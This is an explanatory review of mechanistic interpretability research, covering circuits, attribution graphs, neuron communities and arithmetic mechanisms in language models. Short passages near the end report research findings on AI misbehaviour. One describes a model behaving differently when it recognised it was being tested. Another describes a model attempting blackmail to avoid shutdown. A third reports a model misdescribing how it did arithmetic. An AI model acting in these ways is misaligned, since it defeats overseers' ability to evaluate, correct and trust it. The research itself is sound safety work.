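- *Minimality*: for every component $v$ in the circuit, there is some $K$ for which $|F(C \setminus K) - F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\}))|$ is large.

Suppose a model has two heads, $a$ and $b$, and scores 4 if at least one of them works and 0 if neither does. A circuit containing only $a$ is perfectly faithful but incomplete, because removing $a$ leaves the model's score at 4 and reduces the circuit's to 0. Adding $b$ makes the circuit complete. Removing only $b$ from this larger circuit doesn't change the score, but removing it after $a$ reduces the score from 4 to 0, so $b$ passes the minimality test. A third head that never affected the score would fail it.

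Arora and colleagues measured completeness for subject–verb agreement only in the case where the subset $K$ is the whole circuit. Checking every subset is rarely possible, since a circuit with 26 components has about 67 million subsets.

### Induction heads

The simplest circuit that researchers understand well continues a repeated sequence. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, the circuit predicts "B". Elhage and colleagues found it in 2021 in small transformers that had two layers of attention heads and no MLP layers. It works even for a name the model has never seen, as in "Mira Voss phoned. Mira":

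| Position | Token | What the first head adds | Does it match "after Mira"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mira | – | No |
| 2 | Voss | "after Mira" | Yes |
| 3 | phoned | "after Voss" | No |
| 4 | . | "after phoned" | No |
| 5 | Mira | "after ." | No |

A head in the first layer attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity into the residual stream. Position 2 then holds both "Voss" and "after Mira". At position 5, a head in the second layer attends to position 2 because it is marked "after Mira". The head's other weights copy the identity of the token there, which raises the score for "Voss" as the next word. This second head, called the induction head, has to be in a later layer because its attention depends on information that the first head wrote.

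*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) found that induction heads form abruptly early in training, at about the same time as models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. In small models without MLP layers, removing the heads greatly reduced this ability. For larger models, the evidence was mostly correlational. Researchers usually identify induction heads by where they attend in repeated random text, but a head could attend to the right place by some other mechanism.

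### The indirect object circuit

To complete the sentence about John and Mary, GPT-2 small could find the names, notice that John occurs twice, and choose the other one. Wang and colleagues concluded that it does roughly this. They worked backwards from the output using a form of activation patching that changes only what one head passes to another. The circuit they found has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads:

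| Type | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and mark the name as repeated |
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Mark the word after the first "John" as following that name |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", use that mark to detect the repetition |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the final "to" and turn later heads away from "John" |
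| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Do the same if the name movers fail |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |

The score was the logit for the right name minus the logit for the repeated one. It averaged 3.56 in the full model, which gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. With all activations outside the circuit set to their averages, the score was 3.10, or 87% of the full model's score.

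Removing all three name movers from the model cut the score by only about 5%, because the backup heads took over. A circuit without the backups would therefore be faithful but badly incomplete. Even with the backups included, Wang and colleagues found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, so the circuit was still missing something.

"Interpretability in the Wild" ablated heads by replacing their activations with averages from similar sentences that had three different names and repeated none of them. The ablated heads therefore still carried the information that a name should come next. The circuit explains how GPT-2 chooses between John and Mary, but not why it predicts a name at all. The work took months and covered one sentence pattern in a model that was already old.

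### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An attention head or a whole MLP layer is also a coarse unit, since it does unrelated things in different texts. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a method developed at Anthropic that uses much smaller units and can be applied to almost any prompt. It starts from a transcoder, which learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. Their version is a cross-layer transcoder:

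$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \leq \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ contains the activations of the dictionary entries that read from it, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the predicted output of the MLP layer. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises having many active entries. Because an entry can contribute to every later MLP output, one entry can replace a chain of near-copies in successive layers.

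Ameisen and colleagues first used the transcoder to replace all the MLP layers of an 18-layer model. With 10 million entries, the result agreed with the original's most likely next token on half of the test prompts. They had left out prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident. Half is impressive for a complete replacement, but too low if the aim is to explain a particular answer. For a single prompt, the researchers therefore stay closer to the original:

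1. They run the original model and record where each attention head attends, along with the divisors in layer normalisation. They then hold all of these fixed.
2. They replace the MLP layers with the transcoder and add an error term at each layer and position, equal to whatever the transcoder got wrong.
3. They calculate how much each active entry, input token and error term contributes to each later entry and to the output.
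4. They delete the nodes and connections that matter least, and group entries with similar meanings by hand.
5. They test the resulting hypothesis by changing activations in the original model.

With attention fixed, the total input to an entry is a plain sum. The contribution of a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the direct routes between them, through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. To take made-up numbers, suppose an entry that promotes "Austin" receives 5 × 0.6 from an entry for Texas, 4 × 0.5 from one that promotes capital cities, and −0.4 from error terms. Its total input is 4.6, and Texas supplies 3 of that. The full set of such contributions is an attribution graph.

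The error terms guarantee that the modified model's output is identical to the original's on that prompt, so the match isn't evidence that both models reach the output in the same way. This is why the last step matters. The graphs are also large. Pruning typically removes the least important nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections can remain.

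### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with a transcoder of 30 million entries. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph had a path from "Dallas" to entries for Texas, which combined with entries that promote capital cities to produce "Austin". The graph also had a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model apparently both reasoned in two steps and used a direct association.

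The researchers then suppressed groups of entries in Haiku itself. Without the Dallas group, the Texas entries weakened and the model named other state capitals. Without the group that promotes capitals, it gave answers that weren't capitals. The researchers also replaced the Texas entries with the California entries from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is the strongest result, because the shortcut alone wouldn't explain why the answer changed to that particular city.

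Suppressing a group meant setting it to a negative multiple of its normal activation, so these edits show that the entries can control the answer but not how much they usually do. Replacing Texas with something other than an American state took an even larger edit. The procedure also held activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, which guaranteed some of the agreement between the graph and the effects on other entries. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's output as the most important check.

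### Planning a rhyme

The carrot line that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later used with Opus 4.6 comes from the same study. Haiku continued "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph led back to the line break before the second line, where entries for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. Lindsey and colleagues had expected Haiku to choose a rhyme when it reached the last word.

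Suppressing those entries and activating one for "green" changed the last word only when the researchers did so at the line break, and at no other token. The "rabbit" entries also contributed to the word "like", several words before the end, and suppressing them changed how the line led up to its rhyme. An entry that only made the model more likely to say "rabbit" whenever it could wouldn't produce this pattern.

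The researchers then activated entries for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time. They counted a line ending "like a timid hare" as a success, so the entry may stand for the animal as much as for the word. They found entries for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either Haiku doesn't always plan, or the transcoder has no entry for some planned words.

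### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published cases from these successes, and they say that even those cases capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

One reason is that a graph can show that an error term contributed to the answer, but not what the term contains or what caused it.

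Attribution graphs also don't explain why a head attended to a particular position, because the method holds attention patterns fixed. They show only the information the head moved. In an induction head, finding the position after the earlier "Mira" is most of the algorithm, but an attribution graph would show only the copying of "Voss". The same problem arose when Haiku had to give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Much of the circuit was shared, with 20 of the 27 entries in its multilingual groups active in all three languages. But the step from "opposite" to "large" seemed to depend on changing where attention heads attend, which the method can't detect.

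The labels on the entries can also mislead. In a follow-up in *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) asked a model for the colour of grass and found two active entries that both seemed to mean "green". Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the second had no effect. The second connected to later entries about colour codes, and suppressing it changed the answer when the question asked for the hex value of green.

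Claude Opus 4.7 then guessed which of three to five similar entries would affect a given answer, in ten such groups. It scored 0.457 when given the texts that activated each entry most, on a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5. Adding the words that each entry promotes and its later connections improved the score to 0.355. The usual way of labelling an entry therefore gives very little information about which of several similar entries affects the answer, and knowing its connections helps only modestly.

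### Training a model to have small circuits

Another approach is to train a model whose circuits are easier to find, as Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). During training they kept almost all of the weights at zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then connect to only a few others, which makes it harder for the model to spread a computation over many components.

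The models learned to predict Python code. For 20 simple tasks, the researchers removed as many components as they could while keeping the loss below a fixed target. The remaining circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

In one task, the model had to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first layer, one neuron detects any quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the current position. The circuit still performs the task when the rest of the model is removed, and the model fails the task without the circuit. This explanation covers where the head attends, which an attribution graph does not.

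Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long stretch of other text would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did. Predicting an unfamiliar failure is a harder test of an explanation than reproducing known behaviour.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary, dense models of the same ability. They also tried to link sparse models to existing dense ones, but finding a small circuit in a sparse model doesn't show that a dense model uses the same method.

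### Decomposing the weights

Transcoders and sparse autoencoders learn from activations. Parameter decomposition instead tries to split the model's own weights into parts that each do one job. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey at Goodfire describe one version in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025). It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple components, and a small additional network estimates how important each component is for a given input:

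$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top, \qquad m_c = g_c(x) + \big(1 - g_c(x)\big)\, r_c$$

The estimate $g_c(x)$ lies between 0 and 1, and $r_c$ is a random number in the same range. Training multiplies each component by $m_c$, which leaves the component intact if $g_c$ is 1 and shrinks it by a random amount if $g_c$ is 0. The model's output must stay the same despite this shrinking. Training also pushes the estimates towards zero, so that as few components as possible count as necessary for any one input.

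The network that stored five features as a pentagon in two dimensions has a weight matrix with two rows and five columns, one column for each feature. When only the first feature is active, the network uses only the first column, and shrinking the other four changes nothing. The method finds these five columns as separate components, although ordinary matrix factorisation would stop at two because the matrix has rank 2.

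A decomposition of this kind has no error term in principle, because the components have to add up to the original weights. The method can also split the weight matrices used in attention. It can't guarantee that the estimates of importance are right, since random shrinking tests only a sample of the possible ways to remove components. Most early demonstrations used toy networks with known answers. Goodfire has since applied a later method, VPD, to language models. The finding that Linsefors cites, that fewer components than neurons are active in the MLP layers, is evidence that the weights may have a simpler description than the list of neurons, but it doesn't show that people can understand each component.

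### Neuron communities

If neurons are as readable as Cammarata argues, one could skip the dictionary altogether and look for groups of neurons that work together. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, did so across ten million prompts, without choosing any task in advance. For each prompt, they estimated how much every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B affected the model's top prediction $\hat{y}$:

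$$\text{score} = \left|\, h\, \frac{\partial \log p(\hat{y} \mid x)}{\partial h} \,\right|$$

where $h$ is the neuron's activation at the last token. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer and linked neurons that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict. A standard clustering algorithm then divided the links into thousands of groups, which they call communities.

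One community of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". The researchers tested it on 8,000 prompts ending in "an". They measured how much their edit changed the model's next-token probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the probabilities stay the same.

| Neurons set to zero in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Mean change in probability of the top word |
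|---|---|---|
| The six in the community | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| All but four that are active on most kinds of text | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| All but those four and the community | 0.053 | 0.08 |

Removing the community of six neurons changed the model's top prediction after "Diagnostic services play an" from "essential" to "crucial". Removing six random neurons usually had almost no effect. So six of the 86,016 neurons in these MLP layers account for nearly all of the layers' contribution to this prediction. Removing only these six did more damage than removing almost all the neurons in the layers, presumably because the remaining neurons then pushed the prediction towards words that don't fit. Removing any one of the six had little effect, which suggests that their contributions are redundant.

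The community is also specific, since 99.7% of the prompts on which it passed all the tests ended with "an" as an article. Other communities chose between "is" and "are" after "there", closed brackets, or copied a file name from earlier in the text.

Shilov and colleagues then tested the communities on another ten million prompts. They counted a prompt as explained if removing a community substantially changed the prediction, removing the MLP layers around it also did, and keeping only that community in those layers preserved the prediction.

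| Layers the community must account for | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| At least one | 10.3% |
| At least four | 8.7% |
| At least twelve | 3.3% |

The word "explained" overstates the result, because Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and the tests leave all the attention heads working, along with every MLP layer outside the chosen ones and all the processing at earlier positions. For the file name, the difficult part is finding it in the text, and the researchers haven't tested how the community interacts with induction heads. Still, the prompts are sampled, so the coverage figures are more informative than a list of successes. The remaining nine-tenths may include both communities that the search missed and computations that involve many neurons.

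### Why the laboratories changed course

None of these methods comes close to fully explaining a language model. The most detailed circuits cover narrow tasks or specially trained models, and the methods that work on large models leave out attention or explain only a minority of prompts. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and how well people understand them may widen as models grow.

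In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that over the previous year it had moved away from near-complete reverse-engineering. In explaining the decision, Nanda argues that researchers had found it too easy to fool themselves. The team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstructed activations, without knowing how accurate a reconstruction had to be to be useful. It learned more from tasks with a clear result. For instance, it had predicted that classifiers built on dictionary entries would generalize better to unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't.

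Nanda's example of a better project is a safety test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in 0% of cases, apparently because it often recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They didn't need to know which circuit detects tests. Nanda claims that partial understanding has so far produced more of the practical benefits, but not that ambitious work is useless or should stop.

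The Anthropic team that developed attribution graphs announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had historically aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully. It now prioritizes work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside research that describes models at other levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less. Another is that Claude and other models have misbehaved in ways that need investigating, including attacks on real computer systems. Lindsey justifies the change by these urgent needs rather than by arguing that full understanding is impossible.

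Some researchers still pursue reverse engineering for benefits that the practical projects don't offer. According to *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, a circuit diagram would let people predict how a model will act in novel situations and change its goals safely. A steering vector that works in today's tests doesn't let people make such predictions. Researchers did use the nested-list circuit to predict a new failure, but in a model far simpler than those that raise safety concerns.

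*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to how the new approach measures success. It argues that if every project has to beat methods that ignore a model's internals, researchers will pursue whatever improves a score and neglect understanding. It criticizes natural language autoencoders because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may be invented. A commenter on Nanda's post makes a broader version of the point, arguing that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used. Another commenter replies that most progress comes from modest steps.

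Cammarata argues that the ambitious programme has not been fairly tested. In this view, researchers spent years building second networks to untangle models that weren't tangled, and it would be faster to study neurons and circuits directly, with AI agents running the experiments. The communities found by Shilov and colleagues, also at Goodfire, are an early result of this approach, and their coverage provides a baseline to improve on.

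The two programmes also overlap in practice. Goel and colleagues examined several entries related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, in a scenario where the model could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Only one entry had later connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it, and it was the only one that made the model attempt blackmail when amplified. One scenario is weak evidence about other cases, but in this one the researchers could identify the entry worth monitoring from a partial circuit and not from the usual labels.

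## Arithmetic in language models: one algorithm or many heuristics

Several groups have studied addition in overlapping sets of language models, which makes it a good task for checking whether different analyses agree. Their conclusions sound contradictory. One group found that the models use a collection of heuristics and no robust algorithm, while another found a trigonometric algorithm.

A heuristic here is a rule that applies to a limited pattern of numbers, such as "if the sum is between 90 and 100, raise the scores of the answers in that range". An algorithm is a procedure that works for every input of a given kind. Enough heuristics can get every ordinary sum right, so the difference should appear on unusual ones. The school method of adding digits and carrying handles 77778 + 22222 like any other sum, but rules learned from common sums may not cover a carry that cascades through four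 digits. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) reports that Quirke and Barez found this failure in a small transformer that added five-digit numbers.

### A rough total and a last digit

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using parallel paths, one for the approximate size of the answer and one for its last digit. When researchers asked how it had reached 95, the model instead described the school method, in which we add 6 and 9 to get 15, write the 5, carry the 1, and add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

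The evidence comes from an attribution graph. On the rough path, a dictionary entry for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 led to one for sums near 92. On the exact path, an entry for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 led to one for sums that end in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The researchers found that the same entries contributed to the answer in the conversation where Haiku claimed to have carried the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to develop its own method for doing the arithmetic.

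The entry for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contain no explicit sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That volume came out 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, so its year ends in 5. When the researchers replaced this entry with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The model therefore uses the rule in a broad range of contexts, even though the rule covers a narrow set of numbers.

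### Rules in individual neurons

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found many such rules in the neurons of Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used activation patching to find which components matter for problems with numbers up to 300. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position, and MLP layers from about halfway through the model produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for most of the model's performance.

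The researchers plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers and looked for recognisable patterns. Some neurons activate when a number or the result lies in a certain range, others when it has a certain remainder or certain digits, and a few when the two numbers are equal. The researchers counted a neuron as matching one of these rules if at least 60% of the problems the rule covers were among those that activated the neuron most strongly. By this standard, 91% of the important neurons in Llama 3 8B matched at least one rule.

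For 36 + 59, suppose one neuron raises the scores of answers from 90 to 100, another raises those of answers that end in 5, and a third raises those of odd answers, all by the same amount. All three neurons raise the score of 95, and no more than two raise the score of any other number. Without the neuron for odd answers, 95 would still have the highest score. This redundancy may explain why removing all the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy on the problems that rule covers by only 29 percentage points on average, from 95%. Removing neurons that matched several of a problem's rules reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number that matched none.

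Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics". They expected wrong answers where too few heuristics applied. Instead, the problems that Llama got wrong had more matching neurons on average than the ones it got right, but those neurons raised the right answer's score slightly less.

A rule such as "this neuron responds to sums ending in 5" doesn't explain how the neuron combines the two numbers to detect those sums. Many such rules could still be parts of one procedure.

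### The same sum as rotations

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, nearly the same models as Nikankin and colleagues, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the activation for a number $a$ as

$$h_a = C\Big[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_4}\Big]^\top$$

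where $C$ is a fitted matrix and the periods $T$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100. As $a$ increases, the activation moves along a line while going round four circles, so they call the shape a helix.

To test whether GPT-J uses this shape, they ran it on one sum and replaced the first number's activation with the helix's approximation of the activation for a different number. This raised the score of the answer to the new sum by 7.21. Substituting the different number's real activation raised it by 8.34, and a polynomial approximation with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

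The proposed algorithm is the Clock from modular addition, which adds angles. For 36 + 59 it gives:

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95, if below 100 |

In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9–14 move the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the final position, MLP layers 14–18 build the helix for $a+b$, and later layers turn it into an answer. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices into one. They infer the Clock mainly because the helix for $a+b$ appears and affects the answer, but another way of combining the numbers might also produce that helix. The helix also fit the sum less well in Llama, and they suspect that Llama uses additional methods.

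"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" suggests that models use circles because adding along a line requires too much precision. A line fitted to GPT-J's representations of numbers explained 99.7% of their variance, but adding positions along it gave the right answer for less than 20% of sums with answers up to 100. GPT-J itself got more than 80% of those sums right.

### One adding mechanism for numbers and months

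Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, looked for the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that combine the inputs into a result. They used distributed alignment search to find where the model represents the inputs and the result, for plain sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. In all four tasks, the result appeared at layer 18. They then found 28 neurons in that layer, about 0.2% of its neurons, whose output vectors lie largely in the subspace that represents the result for plain sums.

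Setting these 28 neurons to zero reduced accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%. Removing all the other neurons in layer 18 instead reduced accuracy to 86%, with most of the new errors on sums of two large numbers. The other layers kept working in both tests, so the 28 neurons aren't a complete adding circuit.

The neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For 36 + 59, one group would compute that the answer is odd, another that it ends in 5, and another that it leaves a remainder of 15 when divided by 20. Feucht and colleagues call this base-10 addition. The periods suit decimal numbers, but the neurons don't add digit by digit and carry.

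Each neuron in Llama multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, which suggests how it could combine two numbers. On questions about months, weekdays and hours, in about 17 of the 28 neurons, one weighted sum responds to the starting point and the other to the number of steps. Their product could supply the terms in the trigonometric identities. On plain sums, however, both weighted sums respond to both numbers, perhaps because the model begins combining the numbers before layer 18.

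The strongest evidence that the tasks share a mechanism comes from swapping activations between them. Moving the result of "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make the model answer "February", the fourteenth month counting from January. Moving the result of "six months after August" into a plain sum made it answer 14, or sometimes 114. Every period in the list divides 100, so 14 and 114 are at the same point on every circle.

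Llama often gets "twenty months after October" wrong. On such questions, the swap showed that it had still computed the right total (30 here) 63% of the time. When the total was right, the error came from converting it into a month, a step that Feucht and colleagues did not study.

They could also change the model's answers to questions about months by moving its activations around circles found in plain sums, but only after enlarging the circles to ten times their normal size. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by the same team, therefore calls the account "compelling, but incomplete".

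A later search by Shilov and colleagues supports the choice of neurons. On arithmetic prompts, the 40 neurons that their method ranked highest included 61–93% of the ones Feucht and colleagues had found, depending on the task. The search also found a community of eight neurons for addition in layers 18 and 19. Removing it changed the model's continuation of "43 active cases (40 at the border and" from "three" to "four". But both studies come from Goodfire and concern the same model, so they don't show that other models add this way.

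### What wrong answers reveal

Much of the disagreement is about the level of description. A neuron that follows the period-10 circle is most active for sums with a particular last digit, so Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a last-digit rule. A neuron with a long period is active over a range of sums, like a rule about size. Haiku's two paths also resemble short and long periods. Zhou and colleagues had described a similar division in *Pre-Trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024). Low frequencies approximate the size of the answer, and high frequencies determine properties such as whether it is even. But they found that attention layers computed most of the high-frequency part, whereas the later studies attribute the combining mainly to MLP layers.

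Errors can help distinguish between the accounts. GPT-J got 19.5% of the two-digit sums wrong. Of the wrong numbers it gave, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. If it used the school method, answers 10 too low should occur mostly when the last digits add up to 10 or more, because failing to carry would turn 36 + 59 into 85. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no such tendency.

The Clock explains errors of 10 well. On the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, the answers 85 and 105 are at the same points as 95, and on the circle with period 100 they are only 36° away. If all four circles counted equally, 95 would score 4, 85 and 105 would score 3.81, and 94 and 96 would score only 1.12. Llama's circle with period 20 should help prevent this error, because a shift of 10 goes halfway round it.

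But the other accounts can explain errors of 10 too. If Haiku's rough path gave 89 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85. If the neuron for answers from 90 to 100 responded too weakly, 85 and 105 would tie with 95. So the errors are good evidence against forgotten carries, but they don't distinguish the Clock from a bag of heuristics.

Removing two of Llama's neurons that track odd and even numbers also doesn't show whether the neurons form a circle or follow a rule about odd numbers. On questions about months, removing them made the neighbouring answers more likely, which for 36 + 59 would mean 94 or 96. We would expect this in either case.

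A model that adds using separate rules might handle sums ending in 6 and 8 perfectly but often fail on sums ending in 7, because it never learned a good rule for them. In the Clock, all ten last digits share a circle, so damage to one direction should affect them in a regular pattern. Another test is to look for neurons that track remainders after division by 7 or 13, since Nikankin and colleagues included such remainders among their possible rules. Circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 wouldn't produce these neurons, so if the neurons mattered for plain sums, the Clock would be at best part of the explanation.

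### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

The same question arises outside arithmetic. Someone could predict a planet's path by calculating the gravitational force on it, as Newton did, or by fitting an ellipse to its past positions, as Kepler did. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues tested which method a transformer had learned from examples of orbits. They trained it further on a small dataset in which the correct output was the force at each point, because a model that already uses forces to predict orbits should generalize correctly from a few examples.

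The model predicted orbits accurately, but the forces it predicted didn't follow Newton's law, and the formula researchers fitted to them made no physical sense. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that this failure occurred even with 20 billion tokens of training data and a transformer as large as GPT-2, and that the reason was unclear.

This is evidence that the model hadn't learned Newton's law, but not that it used a bag of heuristics. Fitting ellipses is also a general method that works for any planet orbiting a single star. It would fail if a third body pulled the planet off its ellipse, whereas a large set of local rules could fail on an ordinary ellipse of an unfamiliar size. The test might also miss gravity if the model represented it in a form that further training on forces didn't use, as probes for black and white discs failed to find the board in Othello-GPT.

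### Whether the line is sharp

One can argue that the difference between one algorithm and many heuristics is real. The school method works for numbers of any length because it repeats the same step, so if we know that a model uses it, we can predict that the model will succeed on sums nobody has tried. None of the accounts of language models supports such a prediction. GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100, so a mechanism found in two-digit sums may not apply to three-digit ones. All of these studies used numbers that are single tokens for the model. Gemma 2 9B takes each digit as a separate token, so it must also have some way of combining digits.

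Algorithms and heuristics may not be sharply distinct, because an algorithm can consist of heuristics. The school method relies on memorised facts such as 6 + 9 = 15, each of which covers only one pair of digits. Rules about remainders and size can also determine the answer to every sum in a given range, if they cover all the possibilities. One could describe the transformer that failed on 77778 + 22222 as running a faulty addition algorithm or as using heuristics that work for short carries.

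Sun and Toneva argue that whether two models use the same algorithm depends on the chosen level of abstraction, and that definitions that ignore the level have absurd consequences. Llama's addition looks like a set of rules at the level of single neurons, but at the level of the 28 neurons together it looks like one procedure that the model also uses for months and hours.

The second argument seems stronger as a point about words, but the first is about what matters in practice, which is how far a method extends. Methods can extend to different degrees and in more than one respect. Llama's mechanism also works for months, weekdays and hours, which we wouldn't expect if it had a separate set of rules for each task, but its circles can't distinguish 14 from 114.

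## How claimed mechanisms are tested and how the tests fail

The MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer, has 3,510 transistors, and engineers know what each one does. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) simulated a virtually identical chip starting up three video games and studied it with the standard methods of neuroscience. The aim was to see whether those methods would recover the textbook account, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and moves numbers between its registers and an arithmetic unit.

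"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" first removed transistors one at a time from a simulated microprocessor running three video games. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Each of the rest stopped only one or two games, so a careless analyst might conclude that a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong is specific to that game. But these transistors do small general jobs, such as adding bits, that the other games happened not to need.

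Recording the transistors' activity didn't help much either. Some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but the five that Jonas and Kording examined had no direct connection with it. Granger causality, which infers influence from whether one signal's past helps predict another's future, correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps results. For one game, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Compressing the activity of all the transistors into six signals recovered the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory, which are real but explain very little about how the chip computes.

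Jonas and Kording had the complete wiring diagram and could run any experiment, so a lack of data wasn't the problem. They partly blame the tasks, since starting a game uses many functions at once, and suggest that they would have learned more from removing transistors if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Interpretability researchers use narrow tasks with carefully contrasted inputs, which addresses part of this criticism. Their tests have other weaknesses, which people have found by varying the method or by building networks whose workings they already knew.

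### Patching depends on the comparison

Researchers can look for where a model recalls that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris by corrupting the prompt so that the model gets the answer wrong, then restoring activations from the original run to see which ones bring "Paris" back. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared two ways of corrupting the prompt in GPT-2 XL. One adds random noise to the embeddings of "The Eiffel Tower", and the other replaces the name with "The Colosseum". The effect of restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but hardly peaked at all with the replacement.

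The noise may damage the mechanism that the experiment is supposed to locate. In sentences about John and Mary, GPT-2 small's name mover heads normally give 58% of their attention to the right name. If the experimenter replaces the second "John" with "Mary", they give just as much attention to the other name. With noise, they give 26% to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers, recovers the full score after a replacement but only about half of it after noise, so an experimenter who used noise would underestimate the S-inhibition heads' importance.

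The choice of metric can also hide a component. Two of GPT-2's attention heads lower the correct name's score. If the corrupted prompt has already reduced that name's probability to 3%, such a head can lower it by at most three percentage points. A search based on probability missed one of the two heads, but a search based on the difference between the two names' logits, which has no such floor, found both.

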